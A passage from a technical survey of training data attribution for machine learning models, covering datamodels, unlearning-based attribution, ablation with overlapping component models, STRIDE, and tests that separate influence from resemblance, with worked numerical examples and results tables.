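Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, and another 1.5 million on random tenths. Training one classifier took 17 seconds on a single processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day. The same classifiers can be reused for every query, so the researchers used them to produce a datamodel for each of the 60,000 photographs in the training and test sets.

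Predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with actual margins on new random subsets. Each actual margin was an average over 100 models, which removed most of the randomness of training. Ilyas and colleagues also deleted groups of 10 to 1,280 photographs chosen for their likely effect on a query, which is a harder test because such groups are unlike the random subsets used to fit the datamodel. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.98 for the photographs, and it was 0.94 for a collection of satellite images.

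The datamodels also identified small groups of training photographs on which a correct answer depended. For a fifth of 300 test photographs, they predicted that removing fewer than 40 training photographs would cause a misclassification. The best of several other selection methods, which included gradient scores and similarity, needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed the predicted misclassification for over 90% of the 300 test photographs.

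These results make datamodels the most accurate of the general methods described so far, but only for small classifiers. Like TRAK, datamodels describe the average result of a training procedure rather than one particular model.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Nobody can train 300,000 large language models, so researchers often measure the effects of data on small models and assume that large ones respond the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption by training language models of several sizes on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four put together by data selection methods. They then checked whether the datasets that gave a 760-million-parameter model a low loss on a test also did so for smaller models.

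They generally did, even for a 57-million-parameter model that took 175 times less computation to train. The correlation could be high even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. It was weaker for a 40-million-parameter model that took 370 times less computation, but only on two of the six tests, the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

Datasets that differ this much are an easier case than single documents, because a model of almost any size will predict encyclopedia text better after training on an encyclopedia. For individual examples, the direct evidence is from image classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores with small networks and used them to predict the outputs of a large network retrained on random subsets of its training data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was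 0.21 with scores from the large network itself and 0.19 with scores from a network 1,000 times smaller.

The small networks did almost as well as the large one, but neither predicted the outputs well. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to current estimation methods and the randomness of training, and acknowledge that better methods might show larger differences between scales. For language models, they tested individual influence scores only by using them to select training data for the 760-million-parameter model. Scores from smaller models worked as well as its own, down to models trained with about a quarter of its computation.

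### Unlearning a training example

Unlearning updates a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. It is exact if the updated model has the same distribution as models trained without those data, the definition used in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026). Only retraining guarantees this for a large language model. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls formal guarantees of a close match impractical for such models.

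Approximate unlearning is much cheaper and often uses *gradient ascent*, which reverses an ordinary training step. It moves the parameters along the gradient and so raises the loss on the chosen text:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta \, \nabla L(z, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

To estimate the influence of $z$, one can repeat this step several times and measure how much the loss on the query $q$ rises. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* presents UnTrac, which does this for whole datasets.

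Retraining stops at a new minimum, but gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so the number of steps matters. The model that learned the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 predicts 4, and retraining it without the 10 would lower its prediction to 2. With a step size of 0.1, three steps of gradient ascent on the 10 move the prediction to 3.40, 2.74 and then 2.01, almost the right answer. But the fourth step moves it to 1.22, and after ten steps it is −5.56.

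Duplicates cause a different error. Gradient ascent on one of two identical documents is also gradient ascent on the other, so the model loses what it learned from both, whereas retraining without one copy would have changed nothing. Unlearning therefore comes closer to measuring the influence of a document's content than the influence of one copy.

### Unlearning the output

Unlearning each training document separately would still take too long for a large dataset. The reverse form unlearns the query instead and then measures which training examples the model has become worse at. The two forms give the same score if they use one very small step, since both changes in loss are then approximately

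$$\eta \, \nabla L(z, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta)$$

and the order of $z$ and $q$ makes no difference. Larger steps break this symmetry. In the model that predicts the mean, take 5 as the correct answer to the query and 0.1 as the step size. The formula gives 0.6 for the training example 10. Unlearning the 10 actually raises the query's loss by 0.78, while unlearning the query raises the loss on the 10 by 0.605.

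Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, use the reverse form for diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. Simply raising the loss on the generated picture also damages the model's ability to draw unrelated things. They therefore restrict the update with the Fisher information matrix $F$, an approximation to the curvature of the training loss:

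$$\theta_{-q} = \theta_0 + \frac{\alpha}{N} F^{-1} \nabla L(q, \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the finished model's parameters, $N$ is the number of training pictures and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The score of a training picture $z$ is the resulting rise in its loss:

$$\text{score}(z, q) = L(z, \theta_{-q}) - L(z, \theta_0)$$

For a small step, this is proportional to an influence function with $F$ in place of the Hessian. The method has the advantage of measuring the changes in loss directly instead of estimating them from a dot product of gradients. But the generated picture was never in the training data, so no retrained model corresponds to the one that has unlearned it. The method assumes that the training pictures the model gets worse at are the ones it needed to produce the output.

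### Checks against retraining

Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on a model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the highest-scoring photographs, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much its loss on the generated picture had risen. They repeated this for several other methods, including D-TRAK (a version of TRAK for diffusion models) and cosine similarity between embeddings from the image model DINO.

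| How they chose the photographs to remove | Rise in loss, 500 removed (thousandths) | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Reverse unlearning | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Reverse unlearning without $F$ (10 steps) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Removing random photographs raised the loss by 3.5 whether 500 or 4,000 were removed, so that part of the rise probably comes from training a new model. Removing 500 photographs chosen by reverse unlearning raised the loss by a further 2.1, compared with 1.3 for DINO similarity. Reverse unlearning's lead over D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and D-TRAK did better when Wang and colleagues measured how much the pixels of the regenerated picture changed. Without the restriction from $F$, unlearning was no better than choosing at random.

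The language model tests were smaller. In one, the queries were questions about which number comes after a given one. Two training datasets covered the same task, one with answers in digits and one in words, and two others covered counting the letters in a word. Retraining without each dataset showed that the two on the same task mattered most, regardless of the answer format. Both forms of unlearning also ranked these two datasets highest, while one version of the influence function ranked them last.

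The other test in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* estimated which of eight pretraining datasets made a 125-million-parameter model more likely to produce toxic, biased or false text. With datasets of equal size, the correlations between UnTrac's estimates and the results of retraining were 0.42 for toxic text, 0.74 for biased text and 0.31 for false text. The reverse form's correlations were 0.37, 0.81 and 0.58. These results depended heavily on the settings. On toxic text, UnTrac's correlation was 0.42 with the optimiser Adam but −0.15 with plain gradient ascent. The reverse form performed poorly when each step used only one query example. The researchers chose the settings using results on toxic text, so the correlations for biased and false text are better evidence.

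*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies gradient ascent and gradient descent to generated text. Ascent alone did well, but combining the two did best. Removing the top-ranked training texts and retraining raised the loss on the generated sentences, though this check covered only five queries.

### Where unlearning departs from retraining

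Results from research on unlearning itself show how far the imitation can go wrong. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares unlearned models with a retrained one on a benchmark of news articles:

| Model | Reciting the removed articles | Knowledge of the removed articles | Knowledge of the retained articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
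| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Task vectors, another unlearning method | 56.3 | 63.7 | 54.6 |

Retraining lowered the score for the retained articles by only 0.2, but gradient ascent lowered it by 55.2. Anyone who treated gradient ascent as equivalent to retraining would conclude that the removed articles were responsible for everything the model knew about the retained ones. Task vectors, by contrast, removed almost nothing. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes another incomplete removal, where later analysis found traces of the Harry Potter books in a model that had supposedly unlearned them.

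Better methods can come much closer to retraining. In a classifier experiment in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), the retrained model had an accuracy of 76.0% on the retained classes. Accuracy on those classes was 11.4% after gradient ascent but 74.6% after a method called DUCK, which also reduced accuracy on the removed classes to 0.9%. To improve unlearning, *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) adjusts the model to match the outputs that a datamodel predicts retraining would produce.

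Attribution doesn't require perfect unlearning. Unlearning can greatly overestimate the effect of every training example and still rank the examples correctly. But it isn't enough for the unlearned model to have similar average accuracy to a retrained one, because attribution depends on how the model's output changes for one particular query.

### Models with removable parts

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) avoids both retraining and unlearning by planning for removal before training starts. Dai and Gifford train several diffusion models on overlapping parts of the data and average their predictions at every generation step. To remove a data source, such as an artist, they switch off every component model that trained on that source and generate the picture again from the same random noise.

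The parts must overlap in such a way that removing one source never removes another completely. Dai and Gifford give each source a different code of ones and zeros, and component $i$ trains on the source if the code has a 1 in position $i$. All codes contain the same number of ones. With four components and two ones per code, there are six possible sources:

| Source | Code | Components that train on it |
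| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1100 | 1, 2 |
| B | 1010 | 1, 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1, 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2, 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2, 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3, 4 |

Removing source A leaves components 3 and 4, which together still cover the other five sources. The number of possible codes grows very quickly with the number of components, so 22 components are enough for 705,432 sources. Leave-one-out retraining would need a separate model for each source.

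The removal is exact because no remaining component trained on source A. But sources B to E each lose one of their two components, and the averaged model becomes smaller. Part of any change in the picture may therefore come from these side effects.

Dai and Gifford indirectly compared their method with actual retraining on 384 small images. For each of 1,024 generated images, they checked whether the eight most influential training images included any of the eight most visually similar ones. This happened 272 times with their method and 283 times with retraining, compared with 159 expected by chance. The two methods agree with visual similarity about equally often, but this does not show that they pick the same training images.

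They found that the influence of single sources shrinks as the training set grows. In the extreme case, an output is *unattributable*, meaning that it stays the same whichever single source is removed. To find such outputs, they divided a set of handwritten digits with only black or white pixels into 190 sources and trained 20 components on them. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed the same in every pixel whichever source they removed. Many more pictures from other models changed too little for anyone to notice.

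An unattributable output still depends on the training data as a whole, and removing several sources together might change it. Dai and Gifford studied the effect of removing only one source at a time, so their result shows a limit of leave-one-out influence but doesn't establish whether some group of sources was necessary. They suggest that unattributable outputs might fall outside existing copyright standards, since the model could have produced them without access to any given work.

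### Simulating subsets with activation changes

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep the regression step of datamodels but replace each retrained model with a small addition to a single frozen language model. The method has four steps:

1. Assign every training example to several of $K$ random subsets.
2. For each subset $k$, train a *steering operator*, which adjusts the model's logits $o(x)$ on a text $x$ according to its hidden state $h_x$:

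$$\tilde{o}_k(x) = o(x) + B(h_x)\, a_k$$

All subsets share the small network $B$, and each has its own matrix $a_k$. Training makes the operator improve predictions on texts in its subset while changing other predictions as little as possible. It also encourages the effects of different subsets to be additive.

3. Apply each operator to the query and record how much the loss falls.
4. Find a weight for each training example so that the weights in each subset add up to the recorded fall, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

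The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets to estimate weights for about 11.4 million training examples. Infinitely many sets of weights fit so few measurements, and the penalty selects one in which few examples matter. If only 50 examples influence a query, the theory requires a number of subsets proportional to $50 \ln(11{,}400{,}000/50)$, which is about 617.

Dagli and colleagues tested the scores on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The rank correlations between predicted and actual outputs on random subsets were between 0.158 and 0.179. The best competing method scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models. It was too slow to finish on the largest, where it would have needed an estimated 116 hours, compared with 9.9 for STRIDE. In fine-tuning, STRIDE led on only two of four datasets.

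It is less clear that the operators simulate retraining. Dagli and colleagues say in their introduction that the operators are fitted to the responses of retrained models, but their method section describes training them without any retrained models, and the training objective matches the method section. An operator pushes a frozen model towards the texts in a subset, which is different from training a model without those texts. A query that resembles the texts might benefit from this push even if the texts had little effect on the original model. The evidence that STRIDE measures influence therefore depends on its correlations with retraining, which are higher than its competitors' but still low.

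STRIDE also assumes that only a few training examples matter for any one output. Dagli and colleagues report that this held in their own tests, but Dai and Gifford's results with image models suggest that it may not always hold. If an output depends slightly on many documents, a method that sets most weights to zero will miss most of them.

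## Tests that separate influence from resemblance

A ranked list of documents can look equally convincing whether BM25 or an influence function produced it. Park and colleagues write that judging such lists by eye is subjective and unreliable, because visual similarity between two images doesn't fully capture how one affects the model's treatment of the other. A test of influence has to change the training data or the model and measure the effect on the output.

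### Removing documents and retraining

The removal-and-retrain test is the most direct:

1. Rank the training documents for a query and delete the top $k$.
2. Retrain the model from scratch with the same settings.
3. Measure the behaviour again, for instance the probability of "Vienna".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 after deleting $k$ random documents instead, and compare.

Ilyas and colleagues write the effect of removing a set of documents $R$ from the training set $S$ as

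$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(S) - f(S \setminus R)\right]$$

where $f$ is the behaviour on the query and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training runs.

The test works for any ranking, so it can compare BM25 with an influence method on equal terms. But it measures the joint effect of a group, so a single document could account for all of a large effect. A small effect may only mean that the model can learn the same thing from the remaining documents. The test also takes a lot of compute, because each query needs its own retrained models.

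### Predicting the results of random subsets

The linear datamodeling score spreads the cost of retraining over many queries. Park and colleagues define it in four steps:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, each with the same share of the examples, such as half.
2. For each subset, add up the scores $\tau_i$ that the method gives to the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction:

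$$g(q, S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i(q)$$

3. Train a model on each subset and record its actual output on the query, $f(q, S_j)$.
4. Compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between predictions and outputs, then average it over queries:

$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho\big(\{f(q, S_j)\}_{j=1}^m,\ \{g(q, S_j)\}_{j=1}^m\big)$$

Matching scores can go through the same procedure. In the invented example about the composer Ilse Varga, suppose that each subset leaves out one of the three documents and keeps the rest of the training data:

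| Documents present | Sum of influence scores | Sum of shared words | Actual probability of "Vienna" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookalike, obituary | 0.03 | 11 | 0.31 |
| Lookalike, calendar | 0.08 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Obituary, calendar | 0.13 | 5 | 0.41 |

The influence scores rank the three subsets in the correct order, for a rank correlation of 1. Ranking by shared words reverses that order, for a correlation of −1. The correlation of 1 is circular, because the influence scores came from these same three retrained models. A real test uses subsets that were not used to compute the scores.

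Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough, and the same models can be used for every query. According to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, that is still too many for large language models.

A high score doesn't show that a method can pick out a single important document, because random halves differ in many documents. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the score drops sharply when each subset leaves out only one example. The score also doesn't measure scale, so a method whose estimates are all ten times too large gets the same result as one whose estimates are correct.

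### Taking one more training step

Nobody can repeat the pretraining of a large model for every query, so Chang and colleagues use the tail-patch test. They start from the finished model, keep the pretraining settings, and take one training step on a single retrieved document. Then they measure how much the probability of the answer changed. They average this change over the top ten documents for each query, and then over all queries. Their 5,415 queries require 54,150 separate steps per method, which is still far less computation than one more pretraining run for an eight-billion-parameter model.

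The test measures how training on a document would change the model now, which may differ from how the document changed it during training. If the model already predicts the obituary's text almost perfectly, another training step on it will change little, even if the obituary was the model's only source. An article written after training ended could substantially raise the probability of "Vienna", although it can't have contributed to the original answer.

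The tail-patch test also favors gradient methods, because the dot product of two gradients estimates the effect of one small training step. A gradient method that beats BM25 on this test may not beat it on a test that removes the documents and retrains the model.

### The smallest removal that flips a prediction

For a classifier, one can also ask how few training examples someone would have to remove to change its answer. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, search for such a set with influence functions:

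1. Estimate how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability.
2. Sort the examples so that those contributing most to the current answer come first.
3. Add up the estimates from the top until the probability should cross the threshold.
4. Remove those examples, retrain, and check whether the answer changes.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.61 probability of being positive, and the three largest estimated reductions from removing a single training example are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. Removing all three examples should lower the probability to 0.49 and change the answer to negative. A second version of the algorithm then re-estimates the effects within this set and looks for a smaller set inside it.

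The retraining in step 4 is essential because influence estimates can be wrong even for logistic regression, where they are unusually reliable. Yang and colleagues used logistic regression with word counts as input and found a set for 78% of film reviews. Removing it flipped the answer for nearly all of them. With embeddings of tweets as input, they found a set for 90% of the test examples, but removing it flipped the answer for only 68%.

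In one case, removing a single training example was enough to change the prediction. The classifier had wrongly labeled as negative a review that praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". The removed example was a negative review of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews share some distinctive words and little else, so a word-overlap search might have found the influential example too.

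Ilyas and colleagues run a similar search with datamodels. They remove the highest-weighted pictures in increasing numbers (10, 20, 40 and so on), retrain several models each time, and estimate how many pictures must be removed before the models' average answer becomes wrong. They add 20% to that estimate as a safety margin.

Both searches give only an upper bound on the size of the smallest set, because they may miss a smaller one. Different sets may also flip the same prediction, so the set a search finds is not necessarily the only cause. And a small set may only mean that the prediction was close to the threshold. Researchers can compare a matching method with an influence method by letting each choose which examples to remove and seeing which flips the prediction with fewer removals. However, this count measures only the effect of removal. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, removing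 about 250 chosen pictures was enough to change the answer for half of the test pictures, whereas mislabeling 35 was enough for the same share.

### What retrieval scores measure

Many evaluations skip retraining and check whether a method's list contains documents that someone has labelled as correct. The *mean reciprocal rank* depends on how near the top the first correct document is:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{r_q}$$

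Here $Q$ is the set of queries and $r_q$ is the rank of the first correct document for query $q$. If these ranks are 1, 4 and 10 for three queries, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45. *Recall* has several versions. Chang and colleagues' recall@10 is the share of queries with at least one correct document in the top ten. For a query with $N$ correct documents, recall@N is the share of them that appear in the top $N$.

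The labels determine what these scores measure. Chang and colleagues count a passage as correct if it entails the fact. For ordinary web text, a second language model makes that judgment. They checked 100 of its positive labels and 100 of its negative labels by hand and found that 13% of the positives and 11% of the negatives were wrong. Even without these errors, the labels would show only whether a passage supports the fact, not whether it influenced the model's output.

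For the question about Varga, only the obituary is correct. Word overlap ranks the lookalike first, the obituary second and the calendar third. Influence ranks them in the reverse order, but the obituary is still second, so both rankings get a reciprocal rank of 0.5.

Labels can also favour matching methods. Jiao and colleagues argue that earlier fact-tracing tests rewarded shared wording, so they rewrote part of their data to reduce the overlap between queries and correct documents.

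### Planting facts with a known source

Retrieval scores do test influence if the labelled documents are the only place the model could have learned the answer. The usual way to arrange this is to invent the answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, do so with functions that always return the same value:

1. Create function names and values as new tokens that the pretrained model has never seen.
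2. Write $N$ documents in different styles that teach what each function returns.
3. Fine-tune the model on all of them and check that it has learned the values.
4. Ask for each value in a sentence form that those documents do not use.
5. Compute recall@N for the documents about that function.

The tests change one feature of the data at a time. One version has up to 50 documents for each function instead of one. Another adds one distractor for every real document, using the same sentence form as the query but describing an unrelated function. A method that relies on sentence form will retrieve the distractors. An invented trigger works in the same way. If a model learns to end its replies with a nonsense word whenever a particular code appears, only the documents containing that code can have taught it the rule.

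Planting requires one fine-tuning run for each version and random seed, but no retraining for each query. The labels identify the only source of the *fact*, but other documents can still influence the output. The distractors might teach the model that a sentence of this form ends in a function value, which would make every function value more likely, including the correct one. An influence method could then be right to rank the distractors highly and still lose points. Any single correct document may also be unnecessary, because 49 others teach the same value.

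Invented names are also unusually easy to match, since a rare token links the query to its source. A high BM25 score on planted data may therefore not carry over to facts about common names such as Vienna.

More ordinary planted examples need a further check. Jiao and colleagues mix fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and test whether attribution methods can find them. In a harder version, they add safe replies to similar unsafe requests as distractors. A pretrained model might behave unsafely without any of this data, so they also train models on the harmless examples alone and confirm that these models behave unsafely less often than those trained with the unsafe examples.

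### The same data give different models

Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore divide an attribution method's error into two parts. The first is the difference between the method's prediction and the average output over training runs, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data.

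A single removal can therefore seem to have an effect by chance. If the probability of "Vienna" is 0.40 in a run with the obituary and 0.36 in a run without it, the obituary may have contributed 0.04, or the second run may have turned out lower anyway.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how common this problem is. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training picture, using ten random starting points and the last five checkpoints of each run. For every pair of a training picture and a test picture, they tested whether the leave-one-out effect could be distinguished from noise. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one measured. Researchers conventionally call an effect statistically significant if its p-value is below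 0.05.

| Training data | Average p-value with random starting points | Average p-value with random data order only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 handwritten digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 colour photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |

A well-calibrated test should average about 0.5 when there are no effects, so the 0.692 suggests the calibration is off. The comparison between settings is more informative than the exact values. Noise hid most effects, random starting points added more noise than data order did, and larger models were noisier. These datasets were tiny, so a single example should have mattered more than one document does in pretraining. Some pairs had stable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating attribution methods on those.

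Noise may also explain a result that Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in their paper on *dattri*, a software library for data attribution. On neural networks, every method they tested predicted leave-one-out effects about as well as random guessing, although several did better on the linear datamodeling score.

That score suffers from noise too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that training randomness pulls it towards zero:

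$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of training runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. For a typical query, $\lambda$ was 3.43 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on encyclopedia text. A perfect method would therefore score 0.48 on the image classifiers and 0.85 on GPT-2 with one run per subset, and 0.77 and 0.96 with five.

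A low score may reflect noisy training, and scores from different models aren't directly comparable. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their correction reproduced the usual five-run score with a fifth to half as many retrainings.

### Influence as a change in a distribution

Averaging over runs removes noise, but it also hides some effects. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as drawing one model from a distribution of possible models. The influence of an example is then the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without it. They suggest three ways to measure the difference:

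- the change in the mean, which is the usual definition of influence
- the change in the variance
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the outputs of one distribution to turn it into the other

Suppose every run on the full data gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.40. Without one document, half the runs give 0.10 and the other half give 0.70. The mean is still 0.40, so the document has no influence by the usual definition. But the variance has risen from 0 to 0.09, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.30 because every output has moved by that amount.

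Mlodozeniec and colleagues found examples among handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance much more than the mean, and they confirmed this by retraining. A removal test should therefore report the results of individual runs as well as their average.

To study one particular model, a researcher can instead fix the starting parameters and the data order, as Ilyas and Engstrom do. Deleting a document still leaves a gap in that order, which *LoRIF* handles by shrinking the affected batch from eight examples to seven so that all later batches stay the same.

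### A test on documents where the methods disagree

If BM25 and an influence method both rank a document highly, removing it can't show which of them is the better guide to influence. Documents on which they disagree can. Such a test needs six steps:

1. Choose a query and compute both scores for every training document.
2. Find near-duplicates and treat each cluster of them as one unit.
3. Form two groups of equal size. One contains documents that resemble the query but have an estimated influence near zero. The other contains documents that don't resemble the query but have a high estimated influence.
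4. Draw random groups of the same size, with a similar mix of document lengths and cluster sizes.
5. Retrain without each group, using several random seeds. Within each seed, keep the starting parameters and data order the same for all groups.
6. Subtract the result for each group from the result for random removal, and average over seeds.

The following numbers are invented. Someone fine-tunes a model on 100,000 documents and asks where Varga grew up. The similar group consists of 200 short biographies of other composers, all worded like the lookalike. The dissimilar group consists of 200 concert calendars from Vienna. The table gives the probability of "Vienna":

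| Seed | Full data | Random group removed | Similar group removed | Dissimilar group removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Compared with random removal, removing the calendars lowers the probability by 0.10 on average (95% confidence interval about 0.075 to 0.125), and by at least 0.07 with every seed. Removing the biographies has an average effect of zero (interval about −0.02 to 0.02). The influence method was right about both groups.

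Changing only the seed can shift the result by almost 0.08, as it does between the models trained on the full data with seeds 2 and 3. Someone who trained the full model only with seed 3 and removed the biographies only with seed 5 would see a fall from 0.44 to 0.36 and might conclude that the biographies were important.

Each group can have an effect or not, which gives four possible outcomes:

| Group removed | Larger change than random removal | No larger change |
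| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar, with low estimated influence | The documents influenced the output, and the influence method missed them. | Resemblance was misleading, or other documents teach the same thing. |
| Dissimilar, with high estimated influence | The documents influenced the output, and matching missed them. | The influence estimate was wrong, or other documents teach the same thing. |

If both groups have an effect, each method has missed something. If neither does, the test is inconclusive, and the next step is to remove larger groups. A rise in the probability of "Vienna" would also count as an effect.

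Step 2 keeps duplicates from hiding an effect. If thirty newspapers printed the same obituary, removing all thirty copies measures the influence of the text. Removing every document that reports Varga's childhood, in any wording, would measure the influence of the fact. An experimenter has to choose between these tests before looking at the results.

The groups also have to be fixed before retraining starts, and a method that learns its scores from retrained models, such as a datamodel, needs new runs for the test. Otherwise, random variation in a run could raise a document's score and also appear to confirm it.

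With five seeds, 100 queries would require 1,000 runs for the two groups, plus ten for the full data and a shared set of random groups. Experiments of this size are possible for small models. *LoRIF* used 2,550 fine-tuning runs of GPT-2 to test the removal of 50 single examples with 50 seeds. The disagreement test shows which method to trust when the two disagree, but how often they disagree on ordinary queries has to be measured separately.

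### Adding at the end and removing from the start

The tail-patch test trains a finished model on a document because retraining from the start without it would take too much compute. The two methods can give opposite results. In the one-number model that trained on 2 and then on 4, the 2 raised the final prediction by 0.5, to 2.5. But training on the 2 again at the end would move the prediction halfway back towards 2, lowering it to 2.25.

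Tests of influence disagree mainly because they measure it at different times. In the FashionMNIST experiment by Li and colleagues, replacing deletion with slight upweighting hardly changed the ranking, but replacing re-optimisation with a single training step changed it almost completely. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that gradient methods agreed fairly well with the effect of an extra training step, but none agreed with leave-one-out retraining.

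Several studies show that the effect of an example depends on when it is used in training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) estimates the effect of removing an example from one training step, and finds that examples used early and late in training affect the final model most. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) removed an example about dogs for short periods at different points in training. Removing it around step 6,000 helped the model most in learning about cats, which was also when the estimated influence was highest.

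Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that data which helped a model acquire an ability may add little once the model has it, while data that did little at first may become useful after the model has learned the prerequisites. An estimate of what a document contributed is therefore a poor guide to what it would add now, and vice versa.

People who have only the finished model can't retrain it from the start. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes continuing its training twice, once on all the data and once without the document, and comparing the results. This separates the effect of the document from the effect of further training, which a single continued run would mix together. The comparison still measures how sensitive the finished model is to the document, which may differ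 from the effect of leaving the document out from the start. The two should be closest for documents that the model saw near the end of training, since few later steps could have changed their effect.

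## When resemblance is good evidence of influence and when it is not

Few people can retrain a model whenever a search tool shows them a matching document, so most of them infer influence from resemblance. The inference has three premises:

1. The output resembles the document.
2. The model trained on the document.
3. Training on a document makes similar outputs likelier.

The conclusion is that the document influenced the output. Searching the training data can show whether the first two premises are true. The third has exceptions, such as the page about Ilse Brandt of Graz, which resembles the question about Ilse Varga but trains the model to give a different answer.

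Even if all three premises are true, removing the document might make no difference, because the model could have learned the same output from other data. The argument also needs the premise, which people rarely state, that no other data would have produced the same output. Treating a ranked list of matches as a ranking by influence further assumes that more similar documents are more influential.

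### Close neighbours with small effects

In 2023, Park and colleagues tested that last assumption on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP computes an embedding for each picture and caption. Training raises the cosine similarity of correct pairs and lowers that of the wrong pairs in the same batch. The researchers trained CLIP models on a collection of captioned photographs and chose 100 pairs from outside the training data as queries. For each query, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch. They then measured how much the similarity between the query's picture and caption had fallen, averaging over ten training runs.

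| How they chose the 400 examples | Fall in similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Highest TRAK scores | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's own embeddings | 0.11 |
| Highest TracIn scores | No significant fall |

Removing the 400 nearest neighbours caused a fall of 0.11, which is unlikely to come merely from having less data, because removing 400 of TracIn's choices had no measurable effect. So the neighbours mattered, but TRAK found examples with more than three times the joint effect. Most of those can't have been among the 400 nearest neighbours, or the two results would have been closer. TracIn's result also shows that a method based on gradients can do worse than matching.

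Two of the queries suggest why the lists differ. One showed giraffes, but its caption mentioned only "a couple of animals". The nearest neighbours that Park and colleagues display for it all show giraffes. The examples with the highest TRAK scores have captions containing that phrase, but not all of them show giraffes. To match this picture with this caption, the model had to learn what people call "a couple of animals", and more pictures of giraffes would not necessarily teach it that.

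For the other query, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear, and its TRAK score was negative. A neighbour with a different caption could plausibly have a negative influence, since training on it draws similar pictures towards its own caption. However, the score is only an estimate, and Park and colleagues did not report retraining without that one picture.

As in Wang and colleagues' experiment with generated pictures, resemblance was better than chance at finding influential examples but a poor guide to which ones mattered most.

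### Similar examples that teach different things

Influential examples often look like the query. Ilyas and colleagues found by inspection that the training pictures with the largest datamodel weights resembled the query, whether the weight was positive or negative. Those with positive weights were mostly from the query's class, and those with negative weights were mostly from other classes. If the query is a cat, for example, a training picture of a similar cat helps the classifier label it correctly, while one of a dog in the same pose makes an error more likely.

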